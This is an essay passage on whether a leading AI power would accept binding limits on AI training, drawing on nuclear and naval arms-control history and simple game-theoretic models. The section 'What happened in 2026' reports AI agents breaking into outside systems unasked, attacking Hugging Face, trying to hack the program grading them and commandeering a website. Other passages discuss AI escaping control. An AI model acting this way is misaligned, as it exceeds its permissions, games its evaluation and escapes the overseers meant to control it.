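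Maurer (2018) acknowledges in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* that treaties designed to gain an advantage over a rival often fail. Early in the Cold War, American proposals would have frozen the nuclear race while the United States was ahead, and the Soviets saw this and refused. They signed the 1963 test ban only after they had caught up in testing above ground. More treaties followed once the two sides were roughly level, and Maurer argues that the United States then gained its advantages through rules that sounded neutral. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only those launched from land, not the air- and sea-launched missiles in which the Americans were stronger. A 1991 treaty made the Soviets dismantle half of their heaviest missiles, a type the United States did not have.

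Coe and Vaynman object that wanting superiority cannot by itself explain why rivals fail to agree. Even a government that believes in nuclear superiority should prefer to get it cheaply by treaty rather than pay for it in an arms race. They are right about the leader's preference, but the follower also has to consent. The Soviets expected to catch up, so a treaty confirming American superiority would have left them worse off than the race did. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Maurer explains what leaders want from a treaty, and Coe and Vaynman explain which treaties the two sides can monitor.

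The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles involved both problems. American negotiators first demanded inspections of any suspect site at any time, and the Soviets refused. When American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories, they decided they could not accept the proposal either. The final treaty used much narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

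Maurer's evidence is stronger on American motives than on results. He draws on the private papers of American officials and acknowledges that evidence on Soviet motives is limited. He also reports critics' view that arms treaties mostly ratify a balance that already exists. The Washington ratio may be an example, since Hughes had said it should take account of each navy's existing strength.

### What leaders gave up

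Leading powers have mostly given up weapons they did not need, or a lead they were unwilling to pay for. Nixon gave up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear ones. Johnson's Non-Proliferation Treaty barred countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, while the United States kept its own. The strongest evidence against this pattern is the Washington Naval Treaty, under which the United States scrapped modern ships that its admirals wanted and left its islands in the western Pacific exposed. Even then, it accepted equality only with Britain and kept its margin over Japan, the country it was most likely to fight.

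I would not call these cases typical.

Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and treaties limited only a small part of that competition. Looking only at signed treaties makes leading powers seem more willing to bind themselves than they usually are.

A cap on AI training like the one Scher and colleagues propose would be a larger sacrifice than any of these. The United States has not lost interest in AI as Nixon did in biological weapons, and Congress does not have to fund the US lead because private companies are paying for most of it. The cap would also apply to the leading country, unlike the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, and would end that country's lead. A training limit that kept the current ranking, with a US margin over China like the one over Japan in 1922, would be closer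 to what leaders have accepted before. However, it would give China the same reasons for resentment that Japan had.

Verification would also be harder than it was for battleships. The data centres that train the largest models are big enough to find, but a military training run looks the same from outside as a commercial one. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the powers of the 1930s could have avoided this problem by banning all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to tell a civilian truck from a military vehicle. They add that the ban might have harmed the civilian economy too much to be worth it. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach to AI by prohibiting every training run above their ceiling, whatever its purpose. This makes cheating easier to detect, but the leader has to give up commercial systems along with military ones.

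## Does the fear of losing a lead make limits attractive?

A leader would give up less by accepting a cap on AI training if it expected to lose its lead anyway. A government that thinks its rival will catch up in a few years cannot expect lasting dominance, but for now it can still get terms that suit it, such as a ceiling set just above its own best systems. Once the rival catches up, the two will bargain as equals. By this reasoning, the leader should trade its advantage for lasting rules while it can still set them, as Ikenberry argues postwar victors did when they built institutions to outlast their own strength.

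The example values in Aarne and Petrie's model show how a leader that waits can lose the chance of a favourable treaty. Suppose a treaty is worth 1.4 to the leader and 0.6 to the follower. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the follower, so both do better by signing. If the chances are even, racing is worth about 0.68 to each side, so the follower would reject the same treaty.

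But a follower that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. It can keep building for two years and then ask for an equal share. The Soviet Union similarly refused early American proposals that would have stopped the nuclear race while the Soviets were behind. Waiting is risky only if the leader might win or attack in the meantime.

The leader also has other ways to respond to a shrinking lead. It can try to develop AI faster, deny the follower the means to catch up or, in the extreme case, attack while it still has the advantage.

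### The wasting asset

In a winter 1988–89 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg called the American nuclear advantage after 1949 a "wasting asset". The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, and American officials expected their superiority to last only a few more years. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could reach the United States only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling weapons into harbours. NSC-68, a secret policy paper written for Truman in April 1950, estimated that the Soviets would have 200 bombs by mid-1954.

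NSC 68, a 1950 US policy paper, called for a rapid military build-up. It argued that negotiations on international control of atomic energy had almost no chance of success until Soviet policy changed, and it rejected preventive war. Truman had already ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in November 1952.

Some officials wanted to go further and start a preventive war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said publicly that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Truman's government disowned the speech, but Trachtenberg found that such thinking was surprisingly widespread in the government until late 1954, when official policy under President Eisenhower ruled out preventive war. Officials had a practical reason for caution as well as a moral one. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had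 reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

The United States in 1950 is the clearest case of a leader that knew its lead was temporary, and it tried to prolong that lead. The case is not a clean test, because talks on control had already failed once and American troops were fighting in Korea from that summer. Britain, facing the loss of its naval lead in 1921, accepted equality by treaty. But unlike the United States in 1950, it was short of money and did not expect to fight the country that was catching up with it.

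### Misjudging the monopoly

In 1945 the United States still had its atomic monopoly, and American officials' views on control largely matched their forecasts of how long it would last. Bush and Conant expected it to last no more than four years and wanted to share basic science. Groves expected it to last twenty years, a forecast Truman accepted, and wanted American supremacy unless there was an enforceable worldwide ban on atomic weapons.

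If its nuclear monopoly had been going to last twenty years, the United States could have negotiated slowly and asked the Soviet Union to take the early risks, as Baruch's plan did. But the monopoly lasted only four years, so each month of argument noticeably reduced what the Americans had to trade. More than a third of the monopoly had passed by the vote on the plan on 30 December 1946.

Groves's forecast was open to doubt even then. The Soviet Union could afford to copy the Manhattan Project if Stalin wanted it badly enough, although American policymakers thought the war had left its economy too weak to support an atomic programme. A rough calculation by Carl Shulman, which Zaidi and Dafoe report, puts Soviet output in 1946 at about 14 times the project's whole cost.

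Officials overestimated the size of the lead as well as its length. The war plan, for example, was based on 196 bombs. General Curtis LeMay complained in 1946 that secrecy about the stockpile made it hard for the air force to plan. Both mistakes made the monopoly look more valuable than it was, so any concession looked like a bigger sacrifice. If Truman had known he was bargaining with about seven bombs and less than three years left, Stimson's proposal to impound them might have seemed to give up little.

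A correct forecast would not have been enough, however. In surveys from September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. Many officials also believed that the United States would still have more and better bombs after the Soviets had built one, so they did not expect losing the monopoly to end the lead. Better intelligence about uranium would not have changed Truman's mind either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he lost interest in international control in mid-1946 because he decided that concessions would not work against an aggressive Soviet foreign policy.

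Stimson had a reason for bargaining that didn't depend on when the Soviets would get the bomb. He told Truman that whether they needed four years or twenty mattered much less than whether they would be willing partners once they had it, but few of his colleagues took up the point.

### How far ahead the United States is

Governments in 2026 know far more about their rivals' AI than Groves knew about Soviet physics, but measurements of the American lead still disagree. The most useful ones are in months, because they show how long ago an American model matched today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison covers models up to December 2025.

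Estimates for 2026 differ on whether China is catching up with the United States in AI. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model so far, and concluded that it was about eight months behind leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap was narrowing. It estimated that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July.

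Other figures compare test scores and make the lead look smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports Stanford University's finding that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the state-owned newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because models that all do well on a test can have nearly the same score and still differ a good deal on harder work.

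The latest reports suggest that the American lead is growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese one 47. Part of the difference comes from a recent change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index. The article puts the gap in September at three to six months and projects that it could reach nine.

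Most of these estimates put the lead between four and eight months. All of them compare models that companies have released or let others test, so they leave out any advantage the leader keeps to itself. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June the Trump administration was still debating how to release two of Anthropic's newest models because of safety and national security concerns.

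The average AI lead, about seven months, is very short by atomic standards. The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, and fifteen months passed between Stimson's memorandum and the vote on the Baruch Plan, about twice as long as that lead. But a follower that has stayed about seven months behind for three years is not about to catch up, so the leader has to consider whether the gap is closing as well as how large it is.

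### Whether a small lead grows or leaks away

Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead in AI could compound into a much larger one, as proponents of the dominance doctrine expect. In Epoch's record up to the end of 2025, the gap rose and fell without steadily widening. That is weak evidence against future compounding, which depends on AI systems doing much of the research themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all recently said that their own models speed up their research. If every developer gets this speed-up, the gap may stay at seven months but matter more, because each month brings more progress.

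A lead in AI can shrink in several ways. A developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies made much of their recent progress this way, though several of those companies deny it. Rivals can also learn from published research. A spy who stole a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) would have the finished product at once.

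Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so every follower has access to models at least as capable as the best of these. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap reflects Chinese progress as well as what American companies release.

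Computing power spreads to rivals much less easily. Huawei's next AI chip would do about one twenty-fifth as much work as Nvidia's Rubin when running a trained model, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies partly got around their chip shortage by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the US Commerce Department has now tightened the rules on such rentals. Anthropic has also strengthened its defences against distillation, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. It is too early to say whether these measures reopened the gap, because new American models and a new scoring method arrived at about the same time.

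The United States has so far reacted to a narrowing lead more as it did in 1950 than as it did in 1921. When a Chinese model reached the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard in July, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the country could not risk slowing its AI development with excessive regulation. A leader that believes it can preserve its lead by denying chips to the follower has less reason to trade that lead for lasting rules. A widening lead also weakens the case for a deal, because the leader then has nothing to fear from waiting.

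A trend that makes either the leader or the follower more willing to accept limits tends to make the other less willing. If Chinese companies expect to fall further behind, Beijing gains more from a freeze than it did in the summer, when they seemed close to catching up.

### The threat of sabotage

A leader might also lose its lead to sabotage by a rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading powers are already in this position. If they are right, no state can gain a decisive advantage, so a leader gives up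 little by agreeing not to seek one.

Researchers disagree about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place the paper at the high end of current estimates of preventive conflict and a 2025 study by Burdette and colleagues at the low end. They think an adversary that feared for its survival might accept even the risk of nuclear war. But it would first have to believe that a decisive advantage was possible, that the United States was about to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy its rivals. An attack is less attractive if the adversary doubts any of these, or if it believes the advantage would be temporary, because it could then wait.

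The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because a rival may not know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate from its submarines. But a training run that is close to producing a dominant system may look from outside like any other large run. The rival must also be able to do enough damage to stop the project. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, expects states to sabotage a rival's dash for superintelligence. But it adds that states with their own chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were unsure they could stop the project.

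Precedent gives little support to the idea that weaker states would attack the leader. The team's own example is Iran, whose nuclear programme other countries have repeatedly sabotaged, but those countries were attacking a weaker state. Between 1945 and 1949, the Soviet Union built its own bomb and did not try to destroy the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

Sabotage might work better against the United States than against China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and a changing group of dozens in China, so an attacker would have fewer American targets. But a rival that expects to catch up in six months would rather keep building than start a war, and the temptation to attack grows if it falls hopelessly behind. Even then, the threat gives the leader more reason to spread out and harden its data centres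 than to sign a treaty.

### When nobody knows who will win

Equal rules should be easiest to accept when neither side knows who would win without them. In Aarne and Petrie's example, two states with even chances of winning both sign. But each state acts on its own estimate, so uncertainty helps only if each government recognizes it. If both think they have an 80% chance of winning, both refuse, although they cannot both be right.

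In 1946 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union expected its position to worsen. The United States and China could make the same mistake in 2026 because they are hearing different accounts of how their AI capabilities compare. CAISI tells Washington that the gap is widening, while China's state press tells Chinese readers that it has never been smaller.

Little research addresses how this uncertainty affects the terms states would accept. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, comes closest. He assumes an American lead of about seven months and suggests that the parties' incentives may be sensitive to its size. With a larger lead, a leader mainly worried about the dangers of AI could insist on ending the limits only when the real risk had fallen, even if the other side found that hard to verify. With a smaller lead, both sides would care more about familiar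 terms they can check.

Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. A wrong forecast would then do less harm, because neither side would have to accept today's ranking permanently. He would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to match its members.

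That fear of an outsider is the leader's best reason to act early. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that a handful of companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. A coalition that included the United States and China could keep most other states from competing, but the longer it waits, the weaker its control will be, as algorithms improve and chips spread. The superpowers had a similar motive for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a ceiling like the one Scher and colleagues propose would also bind the leading states.

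## Does danger from its own AI systems give the leader a reason to accept limits?

Unlike the atomic bombs of 1946, AI may harm its owner first. A coalition could keep newcomers out of the race, and the leader might stay ahead of them anyway, but neither a coalition nor a bigger lead would protect the leader from losing control of its own AI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers. Two are familiar from earlier arms races: a rival may pull ahead, and the race may set off a war. The third, losing control of the AI, is new and threatens the winner too. A state that reached superintelligence first might expect to be at the top of a new international hierarchy, but an AI that escaped its control could take that position itself.

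Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require a sudden growth in AI ability, which is also what makes losing control of AI most likely. A government that believes in the advantage therefore cannot easily dismiss the danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

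The link is not certain. AI that found submarines or wrote cyberweapons might undermine a rival's deterrent without being able to escape human control. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a government also accepts more risk when it stands to gain more.

### Restraint without a treaty

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, thinks the danger of losing control of AI could restrain the United States and China without a treaty. He argues that an American company that built an uncontrollable AI would take power away from Washington, and a Chinese company that did so would take it away from the Communist Party, so each government would forbid such systems at home. Both would then share an interest in making everyone else do the same, and an agreement would follow. Tegmark thinks this has not happened because leaders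 misunderstand what they stand to gain and lose. He blames a campaign of reassurance like those that defended tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol.

The usual reply is that a state will risk harm to itself if it believes a rival will otherwise build superintelligence first. On this view, the United States and China would pause only if each could verify that the other had paused too, which is harder than monitoring nuclear weapons. Tegmark's defenders can answer that a government certain that superintelligence would destroy it would gain nothing by building the technology first, whatever its rival does.

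Much of this disagreement is about how certain the danger is. Let q be the chance that a superintelligence escapes control, and suppose it is the same whoever builds it. Victory is worth 1, catastrophe 0 and defeat L, which lies between them. P is the state's chance of winning if it races. If it stops alone while its rival carries on, it can expect

(1 − q) × L

If it races, it can expect

(1 − q) × [P + (1 − P) × L]

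The danger appears in both expressions, so it cancels out. With L at 0.3 and P at 0.8, racing is worth almost three times as much as stopping alone, whether q is 15% or 90%. The two are equal only when q is 100%. If the danger is the same whichever side gets there first, it gives the leader a strong reason to want both sides to stop, but no reason to stop alone.

Tegmark's argument is stronger if stopping reduces the danger, as it would if the rival also stopped, or if the leader used the time to build something safer and still won. But a government that thinks its rival is more careless than its own laboratories will see the danger as a reason to race harder.

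### When the rival has to stop too

Restraint does reduce the danger in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time and a winner that paused never does. The table extends the earlier winner-takes-all example from their model. Each figure is the minimum ratio of a catastrophe's harm to a safe victory's benefit at which the state pauses.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Leader pauses if the follower does | Leader pauses alone | Follower pauses if the leader does |
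|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 95% | always | always | 3.9 |

Two evenly matched states would pause together if they thought catastrophe was twice as bad as victory is good, but neither would pause alone unless it thought catastrophe was almost nine times as bad. Between those thresholds, they would pause only under a reciprocal rule. A leader with a 95% chance of winning needs no such rule to pause, because its chance of a safe victory is about 81% whether it pauses alone or races and risks an accident. If it paused, the follower would still race and would win 19% of the time, but the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 3%, compared with 15% if both raced.

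These figures probably make domestic rules look more effective than they are, because the model assumes that enough care removes the danger completely. Scher and colleagues reject that assumption, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence follow human aims. If they are right, a leader that pauses briefly and then builds one anyway still runs a serious risk.

Whether the leader needs reciprocal limits also depends on how long safety work takes. A leader seven months ahead can lose about seven months of progress before the follower catches up, whether it stops completely for seven months or works at half speed for fourteen. It would have slightly longer if the follower depends on copying the leader's models and slows down too. Precautions that take weeks, such as isolating tests properly or admitting outside auditors, therefore need only domestic rules, as do precautions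 against harm that stays inside the country. Reciprocal rules become necessary when a failure anywhere could harm everyone and the remedy takes longer than the lead lasts.

### A halt led by the two leading states

Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft agreement would hold back superintelligence for as long as safety research needs, potentially decades. A joint American and Chinese halt would delay it by only a couple of years if nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, so the two countries would also have to restrain everyone else, starting with controls on chip exports. If a country went ahead with building superintelligence anyway, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then move to disrupting the project.

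The ceiling on training runs would not be enough, because better methods get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the ceiling in five years would match a run about 240 times larger today. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing specialised work such as self-driving cars. Governments would lift the limits only after years of successful safety research, and once a monitored international project was ready to proceed. Because the political will is missing, Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

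Scher and colleagues' draft explains how a halt would work much better than it explains why the leader would join one. They would attract other states with security and access to AI infrastructure, and put economic pressure on those that refused. This gives the United States little reason to join, because it already has the best AI and would be one of the two countries applying the pressure. They concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025, but they expect political will to appear once national leaders understand the danger, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction sufficient reason for a halt. In the version of Aarne and Petrie's model that treats catastrophe as far worse than defeat, a 10% risk would be barely enough to persuade a leading state with an 80% chance of winning, and not enough to persuade one with a 95% chance.

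The examples of two people whom Scher and colleagues quote suggest that understanding the danger may not be enough to make a leader accept limits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. Both accept much of the team's premise and still run companies at the frontier of AI. A head of government could likewise press ahead, reasoning that a rival state would build superintelligence anyway.

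### What happened in 2026

Until 2026, most of the evidence for this danger came from laboratory tests and expert estimates. Then AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, began accessing outside systems without permission. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei (2026) describes these events in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and adds that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

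There have been other cases. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Anthropic's Claude models got into three companies' systems during security tests, and that Anthropic disclosed a further case in September. It also repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a German website and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI officials kept the incident quiet.

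These incidents are good evidence that AI systems can act against their owners' intentions, but much weaker evidence that the owners cannot stop them. They also show that one country's domestic rules matter to other countries, because an American company's agents caused trouble in Germany.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Without waiting for its rivals, it slowed the growth of its systems for a time, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tightened controls on its research environments, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said his company had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns and had not demanded that others do the same. He argued from this that companies already have good reasons to be careful and that the industry does not need a general slowdown. The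 delays resemble Tegmark's self-interested restraint, but they were temporary, and a company can accept a short delay more easily than a country can give up its lead.

Amodei drew a different conclusion. Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on. By September he wanted one. He said this was because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

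Amodei's plan would start by placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei said this "pacing" would not halt training. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, his options for China range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with a "speed limit" on AI self-improvement in between.

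Amodei hoped for an extra year or two for safety research, which is longer than the American lead, so he asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. The New Indian Express columnist objects that this asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The columnist adds that, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The table only partly supports this objection. Raising the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 95% makes the follower harder to persuade, since its threshold rises from 3.1 to 3.9, but it also lets the leader pause alone. Chip controls are therefore more a substitute for a reciprocal agreement than a step towards one.

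By November Amodei was concentrating on domestic law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slow frontier development. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks the size of the danger depends on the choices of AI developers, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. For someone who holds these views, the danger justifies limiting how the leader builds AI, but also trying to stay ahead.

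### How Washington and Beijing responded

President Trump rejected the call for new restrictions two days after Amodei's September essay. He wrote in a post, reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*, that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and that only China was happy about the campaign against them. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he added. He has also called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".

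China's Foreign Ministry objected to Amodei's plan to keep restricting Chinese access to advanced technology, and the state-backed *Global Times* accused him of a Cold War mentality. Neither denied that AI could be dangerous. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should make sure that AI "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This may reflect real concern, but it is also a convenient position for a follower, which has less to lose from restraint. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American offer of reciprocal limits would be less risky.

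In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported, while calling it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that need watching. The two governments had agreed in September to open a channel on AI incidents, and American officials said in November that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions. Neither step restricts how capable an AI system either country may build. The incidents of 2026 led to voluntary measures by companies and talks between governments, but the leading state accepted no binding limits.

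### Danger and belief in danger

A government responds to the danger it believes in, which may be larger or smaller than the real one. Roussel and colleagues make the same distinction and argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a joint pause more likely. Most of their evidence comes from researchers, company heads and the public, but heads of government would sign a treaty, and in 2026 their views could be very different. Partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei, who had thought a slowdown impossible, became its best-known advocate, while Trump called the fear behind the proposal a hoax.

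Trump's belief that "whoever wins AI, wins" also discourages restraint. It implies that losing is worth almost nothing, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues that assumption leaves the least room for a joint pause. A leader who concluded that second place is survivable might therefore become more willing to accept limits, even without fearing AI more than before.

Sceptics' reasons for discounting the warnings suggest what might change their minds. *The Blaze*, a conservative American outlet, recalls that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and the predicted harm did not follow. The outlet's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) asks people who raise the alarm to specify which decisions endangered people, what the evidence is and which safeguards would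 help. An incident report that answered those questions would probably persuade such readers more than another estimate of the chance of extinction.

Who delivers the evidence also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Warnings from a company that would benefit if its competitors slowed down are easy to dismiss, even if they are sincere. Findings from a government's own testers would be harder to dismiss. Reports by embedded evaluators might be too, if governments trusted the evaluators' independence and saw their findings before the company edited them.

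Tegmark's framing might persuade leaders who are unmoved by warnings of extinction. A leader who doubts that AI could kill everyone may still believe that a company's runaway system could disable the state's networks or ignore its orders. That threat is closer to those governments already guard against, and the 2026 incidents are better evidence for it than for extinction. But a government that saw the danger this way might respond by taking control of the laboratories and continuing to develop AI, which would restrict its companies but not the state itself.

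A serious accident would be the most persuasive evidence of the danger, as Hiroshima was for atomic weapons, but by then it might be too late for a limit to help. Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because researchers cannot reliably predict when one will appear. Good precautions also make the danger harder to see, because they prevent the accidents that would convince sceptics. The deadline for Amodei's forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet falls between March and September 2027. If no takeover happens, sceptics will probably call the forecast a false alarm, as they do the warnings about GPT-2. But he predicted only that a swarm could do it, and the precautions he called for may be what prevented it.

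## Can public opinion and ratification politics bring about restraint?

President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover, but many American voters did not. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults told the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it too slow. If voters can push a leading state to accept a binding limit, its head of government doesn't have to share their fear. Americans have tried this over the atomic bomb and then nuclear testing, and the results depended heavily on how the Senate approves treaties.

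### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a game that a government plays at two tables at once, bargaining with foreign governments at one and with legislators, companies and interest groups at home at the other. The government needs these domestic groups' support to carry out whatever it agrees abroad. Putnam called the agreements that could win enough support at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can reach an agreement that both will ratify only if their win-sets overlap.

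His opening example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Each policy had supporters at home who were too weak to get it adopted alone, and the foreign government's demand helped them win.

A strict ratification rule shrinks a country's win-set, the range of agreements it could ratify. This can block an agreement that a majority wants, but it can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will reject anything less generous. The payoffs from Aarne and Petrie's model show both effects. Suppose a treaty gives the leader and the follower a total value of 2 to divide. Racing was worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.27 to the follower in the earlier example, so both prefer any treaty that gives the leader between 1.08 and 1.73.

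When all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 of them, so it has to satisfy the 34th most reluctant senator. If that senator sees no risk of catastrophe and a 95% chance of winning, they would value racing at about 1.43. The president can then sign only a treaty worth between 1.43 and 1.73 to the United States, since the follower would refuse anything higher, and a follower that wants any treaty has to concede more than before. But if the senator also values victory at 2 instead of 1.5, they would value racing at 1.9, and the follower would refuse every treaty the Senate would pass.

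Public opinion can bring about a treaty if it moves the senators whose votes decide ratification, but a large national majority that does not worry those senators will have little effect.

### The atomic secret

In the autumn of 1945, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb began a campaign for international control. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, lobbied Congress and told audiences that other countries would soon have the bomb and that there was no defence against it. They helped defeat a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy. Along with public fear, their campaign helped put international control on the government's agenda.

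The same public did not want to share the bomb, and members of Congress were even more opposed. In a September 1945 poll of 61 of them, 55 were against sharing the secret of the bomb with any other country. The idea that it depended on a single secret was mostly mistaken. The physics was widely known, and the government had published a long official account of the project in August. A lack of uranium, factories and engineering experience held the Soviet Union back.

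The belief that the United States held an atomic secret limited its diplomacy well before any treaty reached the Senate. In December 1945, when Byrnes was about to leave for Moscow, Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican senator on foreign policy, protested to Truman that Byrnes might give away atomic information before any system of inspection existed. Two months later a radio broadcaster revealed that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada, and Canadian police began making arrests. A Senate committee drafting a law on atomic energy at the time replaced a section on spreading information with one on controlling it.

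Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. The act barred the government from exchanging information on its industrial uses with any country, even Britain, until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed. A treaty could have overridden this, but until one took effect, the president could no longer offer industrial knowledge as an early concession to win Soviet trust.

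In Putnam's terms, Congress had made the American win-set smaller. This gave Baruch no useful leverage, because Stalin could build his own bomb instead of accepting a deal. The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists' warnings may even have prepared Americans to support nuclear superiority. That is plausible, since people who fear a weapon and distrust the other side have good reason to want more of it.

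### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

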